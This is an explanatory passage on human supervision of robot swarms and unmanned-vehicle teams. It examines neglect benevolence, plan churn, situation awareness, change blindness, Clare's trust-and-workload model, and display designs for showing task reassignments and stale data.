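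The experiment supports part of the idea. Waiting helped the swarm hold together, but without the predictive display operators found significantly fewer targets than they did with no delay. The delay itself makes steering harder, which could hide a benefit of waiting. The condition with the predictive display is more informative, because operators still gave about a third fewer commands and the number of targets they found was not significantly different from that with no delay. This suggests that many of the commands in the first condition were unnecessary. A direct test would ask people to wait without delaying their messages.

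In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) gave neglect benevolence a formal definition, proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and showed how to calculate the best time to give a new command.

A simple invented case shows how waiting can be quicker. Suppose that robots start bunched together and move apart towards whatever spacing the operator has ordered, slowing down as they approach it:

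*spacing after t seconds = g + (s₀ − g) · e^(−t/10)*

Here *s₀* is the starting spacing and *g* is the ordered spacing. The operator has just ordered 10 metres but now wants 5. If the operator gives the new order at once, the robots take 39 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the new spacing. If the operator waits 6.9 seconds, the robots are already 5 metres apart and only have to stay there. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the robots are 8.6 metres apart and have to move closer again, which takes 56 seconds in total, including the wait.

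An operator can't do this calculation during a mission, and Nagavalli and colleagues suggest that software should work out the timing. But in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people could learn to approximate the best timing in a task where a swarm changes shape. They did better with displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement.

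#### From swarms to vehicle teams

Unlike a swarm, a team of four vehicles running CBBA agrees so quickly through its auction that an operator gains almost nothing by waiting for it to finish. The flight to the next task takes much longer. A revised task list can make a vehicle turn round shortly before it reaches its target, which wastes the time already spent on the flight. This would be the equivalent of disturbing a swarm before it has settled. Maere and colleagues saw poorer tracking with more replanning, and Hart found that busier operators' vehicles tracked slightly less well. Both results fit this account, but neither shows that interrupted flights were the cause.

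Waiting is also a mistake when the operator has information that the software lacks. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, a 2020 study that reviews earlier experiments on swarms and robot colonies, describes work in which little operator influence was best when the robots had reliable information, but a lot was better when their information was wrong or incomplete. Swarms also needed human help around obstacles and in narrow passages, though operators who exerted too much control never let the automation work.

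For a vehicle team, this suggests treating two kinds of review differently. If an operator has just learned that a boat is hostile, the new plan should go out immediately. If the planner has only found a slightly better arrangement of known tasks, the operator can let the vehicles finish what they are doing. The OPS-USERS experiments used the same green button and the same timer for both kinds of plan.

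### How often, but not how much

With a longer interval between prompts, operators probably also had more changes to take in at each review. If one new task appears each minute, a plan offered after two minutes contains two new tasks on average, while a plan offered after 30 seconds contains one only about half of the time. The effect of the interval therefore reflects both how often operators were interrupted and how much the plan changed each time. The analyses report how often people reviewed plans, but not how many tasks differed between successive plans.

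The experiments are even less informative about the effect of vehicles swapping tasks. Vehicles could keep swapping approved tasks whatever the prompt interval, so if the swaps confused operators, they could have done so in every condition, and comparing the intervals wouldn't reveal it. An experimenter could separate the effect of the swaps from that of prompt frequency by prompting every operator every 45 seconds and varying whether each plan reassigns one task or eight.

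*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) comes closer to varying the size of a change, although the change was in the number of robots an operator had to monitor. Workload stayed high when the number fell slowly, and operators adjusted more easily when it rose slowly. Both effects disappeared when the changes were large, and performance hardly varied throughout.

This result suggests that several small changes may not always be easier on an operator than one large change. However, these operators only monitored the swarm, and the changes added or removed vehicles rather than reassigning them. If workload also stays high for a while after a reassignment, a planner that simplifies its plan in many small steps could keep the operator busy for longer than one that makes the whole change at once.

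## What changing plans do to situation awareness and trust

An operator can review plans at a comfortable pace and still lose track of which vehicle is doing what. In 1995, Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A change of plan can cause a failure at any level. Trust is a separate problem, because an operator may notice every change and still think the planner is making bad ones. In a doctoral thesis on collaborative scheduling, Clare uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust in automation, which is the expectation that the software will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could come to harm.

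### Three ways to lose track

In the three-vehicle example, a small change in one score switched the plan from A1, B3, C2 to A2, B1, C3. An operator who was reading a chat message at that moment may miss all three turns and still believe A is heading for task 1. If the command centre then asks which vehicle is dealing with the boat there, the operator will give the wrong answer, even though the task list on the screen is correct.

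Another operator may see A turn but not know why. A could be short of fuel, B could have drifted closer to task 1, or the planner could be reacting to noise in its data. All three causes look the same on the map but call for different responses. The operator should check that the team can still cover its tasks if A is short of fuel, but doesn't need to do anything if B is closer.

An operator who knows why A turned may still not know where it will go next. Clare notes that the behaviour of decentralised planners emerges from exchanges between vehicles and is sometimes hard to predict. The operator may therefore order a search of an area that a drone was about to cover, or ignore an area that no vehicle will reach. With the noise assumed earlier, the plan changed 26 times a minute, and even an operator who noticed every switch would not know where A would be in two minutes.

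### Changes that people don't see

People often miss a large change in a scene if something diverts their attention while it happens, which psychologists call change blindness. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* reports a test in which participants had to pick out which of eight objects of interest on a naval display had changed. They needed two or more selections on nearly a third of trials, and on 15 per cent they were doing no better than random guessing after three wrong selections. In an experiment published in 2005, people watching a simulated airspace missed about 13 per cent of critical changes, such as the appearance of a new aircraft.

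These participants were looking for changes, whereas a vehicle operator has other work and may not expect any. *Enhancing change detection of the unexpected in monitoring tasks* describes unexpected events as particularly difficult to detect. The single screen in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues made changes even harder to notice, because the Schedule Comparison Tool covered the map. If two drones swapped targets during a review, they had already turned by the time the operator saw the map again. However, a reassigned drone flies its new route for several minutes, which gives the operator more time to notice. The percentages from naval and airspace displays therefore can't be applied directly to vehicle teams.

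The size of a change may matter because each additional reassignment is another one the operator could miss. If an operator misses each reassignment with a probability of 13 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of catching every change is 87 per cent when one vehicle switches, 66 per cent when three do and 33 per cent when eight do. In practice, one distraction can hide several changes at once, so an operator would probably catch all eight more often than this but miss several together when distracted.

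Researchers could test this directly by varying the number of reassignments, pausing the simulation and asking the operator which vehicle has each task, why the assignment changed and where the vehicle will go next. Suitable methods already exist. De Visser and co-authors made change detection one of four tasks for people supervising simulated air and ground vehicles, and showed that the procedure was sensitive enough for a complex display with several windows. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists, by level, what an operator needs to know when guiding a swarm to a target. The first level includes the robots' positions and the time left, and the second includes their distance from the target and how many are near it. A similar list for a vehicle team could include each vehicle's current and previous task.

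This method measures awareness, but it has not yet been used to measure how plan changes affect it. Neither *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* nor the OPS-USERS experiments varied how many assignments changed, so none of this work shows how awareness or trust responds to the rate or size of plan changes.

### How a better plan can look like a mistake

Lee and See identified several bases of trust in automation. Clare lists three of them: predictability, or how well a person can anticipate what the software will do; dependability, or how consistently it behaves; and reliability, or how well it performs. Churn can damage the first two while the third improves. When the three vehicles switch tasks, the plan's score rises by 1.2 per cent, but on the map the operator sees only the vehicles abandoning what they were doing. If the scores shift back and the vehicles turn round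 again, the planner appears inconsistent, although each choice was correct given its data.

Comments from 48 people who supervised simulated vehicles in Clare's final experiment support part of this account. One wrote that they lost trust whenever an unexpected path appeared on the screen. Another complained that vehicles moved in directions "that didn't seem logical". When asked how their trust had changed, 42 per cent said it had fallen, 17 per cent said it had risen and 21 per cent said it had both risen and fallen. However, Clare didn't relate these answers to the number of reassignments, and a path can be unexpected even when it belongs to a vehicle's first task.

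The simulation with 24 rescue robots produced similar evidence. Many operators said they couldn't trust the planner because robots went back to places they had already explored, sometimes several times, and left others unexplored. Operators also spent significantly more time driving robots by hand in later trials than in earlier ones. Clare interprets this as a loss of trust, though the operators may also have become better at driving.

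An operator who distrusts the plan is likely to intervene, and the intervention can change the plan again. The participant who disliked unexpected paths usually added search tasks to influence the route, but this did not always work. In OPS-USERS, every new search task triggers a notification that encourages the operator to replan. When the operator accepts the new task list, the vehicles bid again, so an attempt to correct one route may alter several others. One of these changes may surprise the operator and lead to another search task.

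Data from an earlier experiment, in which 30 people each ran two 20-minute missions, support two of the links. Operators who were less satisfied with the planner created more search tasks (a correlation of −0.394), and more search tasks were associated with more plan reviews (0.567). But Clare did not count how many reassignments followed each search task, so the complete cycle remains an inference.

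Intervention is not necessarily bad, either. In the same 60 missions, Clare compared the 11 that covered the most area with the 26 that covered the least. Operators in the best missions created more search tasks, reviewed plans more often, spent less time on each review and were less satisfied with the planner. Their teams searched 76.6 per cent of the area on average, against 53.2 per cent in the weakest missions and 56.2 per cent in a mission where the operator accepted every plan. The operators in the best missions had good reason to distrust the planner's search pattern, so persuading them not to intervene would probably have made the results worse.

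### Clare's model of trust and workload

Clare combined these relationships in a computer simulation called the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model. The simulated operator starts with a level of trust and an expectation of how quickly the team should search new ground. The model then repeats these steps throughout the mission:

1. The operator perceives the team's search rate after a delay.
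2. The model calculates the gap between expectation and perception, *(expected rate − perceived rate) / expected rate*.
3. A larger gap lowers the operator's opinion of the planner's ability, and trust moves gradually towards that opinion.
4. Lower trust leads the operator to create more search tasks and review more plans.
5. The search tasks change how fast the team covers new ground, and the extra work raises the operator's utilization.

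The gradual movement in step 3 represents the inertia of trust. If trust starts at 80 per cent, the operator's opinion of the planner suddenly drops to 40 per cent and the time constant is five minutes, trust falls to about 55 per cent after five minutes and 45 per cent after ten. A brief mistake therefore lowers trust only slightly, but trust takes time to recover from a long run of mistakes.

Three feedback loops result. In the first, slow searching lowers trust, the operator intervenes and the search speeds up again. In the second, the operator's expectations drift towards what the team is achieving, so the gap between the two can close without the team improving. In the third, each intervention achieves less once utilization passes 70 per cent, and nothing at 100 per cent, so an overloaded operator sees poor results, tries harder and becomes more overloaded. In one of Clare's simulated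 missions, this third loop seemed to begin at about 80 per cent utilization.

The CHAS model doesn't include the number of assignments that change. Trust in the model depends only on how fast the vehicles search new ground, so a planner could reassign every vehicle every second without losing trust, as long as the search rate didn't fall. Situation awareness in the model has the same limit, because the operator perceives, understands and predicts only the search rate. Designers therefore can't use CHAS to predict how much reassignment people will tolerate.

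Clare explored what might happen if very frequent interventions disturbed the vehicles, as neglect benevolence implies for swarms. Performance then fell sharply when the operator's starting trust was below 50 per cent, because distrustful operators intervened too often. Clare assumed the size of the disturbance for the demonstration rather than measuring it.

#### How well the model fits

Clare first fitted the model to the 60 missions used to build it, and then to the busier experiment with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds. The R² values below measure how closely the simulated curve follows the average data over the mission, where 1 is a perfect match.

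| Missions | Area searched | Utilization | Search tasks created | Plan reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 original missions | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| The 26 with the least area searched | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| The 11 with the most area searched | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Busier missions, 30-second prompts | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.78 | Set in advance |
| Busier missions, 45-second prompts | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.96 | Set in advance |

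The match for area searched is less impressive than it looks. The map has 4,150 cells, and CHAS assumes that the planner alone searches 2.9 new cells a second at first, slowing as fewer unsearched cells remain. If the operator adds a constant *h* cells a second, the share searched after *t* seconds is

*1 − e^(−(2.9 + h) · t / 4150)*

With *h* at 0, the formula gives 57 per cent after 20 minutes, close to the obedient operator's 56.2 per cent. With *h* at 2, Clare's estimate for the best missions, it gives 76 per cent, close to the 76.6 per cent those missions achieved. The formula has no term for trust, so a good match for area searched is weak evidence that the model handles trust correctly.

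Plan reviews are more relevant to replanning, and the model hardly reproduced how they varied during a mission. In the model, reviews simply follow search tasks. For the busier experiment, Clare used a fixed review rate instead. Neither experiment recorded trust during the mission, so software fitted the trust settings to the other data. Clare also adapted the model to the rescue-robot simulation, but a new experiment was needed to check what people felt.

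### Influencing trust before the mission

That experiment tested whether telling people about the planner beforehand would change how they worked with it. After training, 16 of the 48 participants read favourable quotations from earlier users, 16 read critical ones and 16 read nothing. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) gives two examples: "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with" and "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler." Each person then ran two 20-minute missions. Every two minutes, they used a small window to rate their trust, how well the system was performing and how well they expected it to perform.

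Before the missions, people who had read favourable quotations about the planner rated their trust 13.8 per cent higher than those who had read nothing, and the difference persisted during the missions. The critical quotations did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing, although The Psychologist reports that they lowered it. At the end of the experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire, so experience with the planner seems to have outweighed what people had read about it.

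Clare had used CHAS to predict that the teams would search 68.6 per cent of the area after critical quotations, 62.7 per cent after none and 60.3 per cent after favourable ones. In the full group, the quotations made no detectable difference to the area searched (*p* = 0.984). In a separate analysis of the 18 people who played video games at least weekly, those who had read critical quotations searched more of the area than those who had read favourable ones (66.0 against 59.6 per cent), created more search tasks and reviewed plans more often.

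*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, by Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), presents this as a 10 per cent improvement and concludes that influencing trust had a substantial effect on performance. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the comparison involves five people against six, Clare made it after the main test had found no significant effect, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.086). A narrower comparison, limited to gamers who had seen one version of the display, was significant (*p* = 0.046), but it included even fewer people.

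Lower trust may also have led to mistakes and slower responses. Operators destroyed a target by mistake in 14 of the 96 missions, and 11 of those missions were run by people who had read criticism. This group was also 61 per cent slower to answer chat questions at one point in the mission, and 46 per cent slower at another, than the group that had read praise. Clare suggests that the operators who had read criticism had less attention to spare and misread or missed an order not to fire yet. Operators who keep checking on the vehicles may find more to correct but miss more important messages.

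The ratings fit one part of the model. On average, people expected more than they thought they were getting. The gap grew to about 10 per cent during the mission, and trust declined. But people rated their expectations, what they were getting and their trust at the same moments, and other things also changed as the mission went on, so the ratings can't establish that the gap caused the decline. The quotations changed what people thought of the planner but not how often the plan changed, so the experiment can't show whether a steadier plan would have kept their trust.

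### The risks of a steady plan

A plan that never changes can look as wrong as one that changes constantly. If a hostile boat appears and no vehicle turns towards it, the operator may reasonably conclude that the planner has missed it. Several complaints in Clare's experiment were of this kind, from people who wanted the plan to change more, or at least differently. One participant's trust decreased when the planner "would fail to assign a task", and another's when it put low-priority tasks ahead of high-priority ones.

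Stability could also make operators less attentive, because they have little reason to check a planner that never surprises them. The gamers who had read praise may have shown automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. They clicked the mouse less than any other group, and their teams searched less ground than those of the gamers who had read criticism. Operators' attention also wandered in Hart's four-hour missions, where little happened. But neither experiment varied the plan's stability, and some of Hart's distracted operators did well, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

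A sensible aim is to make plan changes match events the operator can see. When the hostile boat appears, one drone should turn towards it, and the others should keep their tasks unless moving them brings a clear gain. The operator then has an obvious explanation for the change and fewer vehicles to check. Aiming only for the fewest possible changes would mean that no drone responds to the boat.

### Showing what has changed

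The simplest display remedy is to highlight each vehicle that has a new task. The display should compare the current plan with the one the operator last saw, not the one from a second ago. If vehicles A and B swap targets while the operator is reading a message, both icons should still be highlighted when the operator looks back at the map. If they have already swapped back, highlighting them would suggest a change that no longer exists, though a small count of recent swaps would show that the plan had been changing.

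Highlighting works badly if the planner is unstable. At 26 changes a minute, a ten-second highlight would almost never go out, and operators would learn to ignore it. A useful display therefore requires damping the plan as well.

The side-by-side schedules in OPS-USERS let operators compare the overall quality of plans but don't identify which vehicles would switch tasks. A list of differences, with lines such as "A: task 1 → task 2", would identify them. All the operators in these experiments had the side-by-side view, so the results can't show how much it helped or whether a list of differences would have helped more.

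The planner could also hold changes until the operator looks. OPS-USERS holds new tasks until the operator approves them, but it doesn't hold swaps of approved tasks. Holding the swaps too would keep the vehicles' assignments as the operator last saw them. But it would also stop a drone that is short of fuel from handing over its target while the operator is busy, and several minutes of small changes would arrive together. A compromise would let urgent swaps through at once and hold optional ones until the next review. The OPS-USERS experiments didn't test whether this would improve awareness.

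A history of recent changes would help an operator who has been away from the map. If the display shows only the present, operators have to remember what it looked like before. An entry such as "14:02, A gave task 1 to B, low fuel" shows what changed and why, and the vehicle's planned route shows where it is going. Clare's display tests did not include a history of reassignments or highlighting.

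There is better evidence for letting operators see and influence the planner's goals. In the experiment with changing rules of engagement, Clare and colleagues compared two versions of a panel for setting those goals, one that let operators choose a single goal at a time and one that let them combine several. When operators could combine goals, they had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they adjusted the goals less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly. This version gave operators both more control and more insight into the planner, so either could explain the benefit. One participant in Clare's later experiment did mention the insight, writing that trust rose when the planner "visibly showed how assignments changed" after an adjustment.

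Giving people the control they like doesn't always produce better plans. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and co-workers in which six people planned drone missions in advance. The participants gave the highest ratings to the interface that let them adjust the planner's goals most freely, and trusted its solutions more. But an interface without that freedom produced the best plans when scored on mission time and target value. The score left out risk and distance, which the participants had also considered.

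More feedback can also discourage people. In Clare's final experiment, a graph showed the area searched so far against a reference line, which came from the best earlier missions for half of the participants and from the weakest for the other half. Of those who saw the higher line, 79 per cent wrote that they had felt pressure or frustration, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Their confidence in their own performance was also 30 per cent lower, and they didn't search more ground than the others. Some blamed the planner, since they could see they were behind but had no direct way to steer a vehicle. A display that highlights every reassignment could frustrate operators in the same way if they can't do anything about the ones they disagree with.

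### When the display falls behind the vehicles

All of these remedies depend on the ground station having the current plan. But the vehicles in OPS-USERS can keep trading tasks when the link to the ground fails, and the screen may still show A flying to the boat after B has taken over. Even an operator who watches the screen carefully will then wrongly feel sure that A is still going.

The chance that a delayed display shows an outdated task depends on how often the plan changes and how long the delay is. Suppose each vehicle changes task at random moments, once every five minutes on average, and the display is 30 seconds behind. The chance that a given vehicle has changed task since it sent the displayed data is *1 − e^(−0.5/5)*, or about 10 per cent. If frequent replanning causes a change every 30 seconds on average, the chance is 63 per cent. It is also 63 per cent if the vehicles change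 task every five minutes on average but the link has been down for five minutes.

*Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010) tested OPS-USERS with delayed messages and with fewer links between its parts. Performance at searching and finding targets dropped only slightly, and not steadily, as communication deteriorated. Tracking targets and destroying hostile ones got worse as delays grew, especially in poorly connected networks. Southern also tested whether more frequent replanning could make up for the losses and found no evidence that it could. The simulations used a program imitating an average operator instead of a person, so the losses come from the vehicles' coordination and don't include any confusion that an outdated display would cause.

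In Clare's final experiment, human operators each completed two missions, one of them with the graph of area searched running two minutes late. With the late graph, they corrected the labels of 52.6 per cent of the unidentified targets they had found, compared with 71.4 per cent when the graph was up to date (*p* = 0.002). The area searched did not differ significantly. It isn't clear why the delay would have affected the labels, because the information about those targets came through chat messages, which were not late. The map also stayed current, so this was a much milder problem than a display showing the wrong assignments.

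Predicting the robots' positions helped operators cope with delay in the swarm experiment by Walker and colleagues. Prediction is harder when vehicles may have traded tasks, because a drone's last known course is a poor guide if it now has a different target. The display can at least show how old each vehicle's data is and mark its assignment as unconfirmed once the data passes a certain age. When contact returns, the display can list the trades made in the meantime, so the operator doesn't have to search the map for them.
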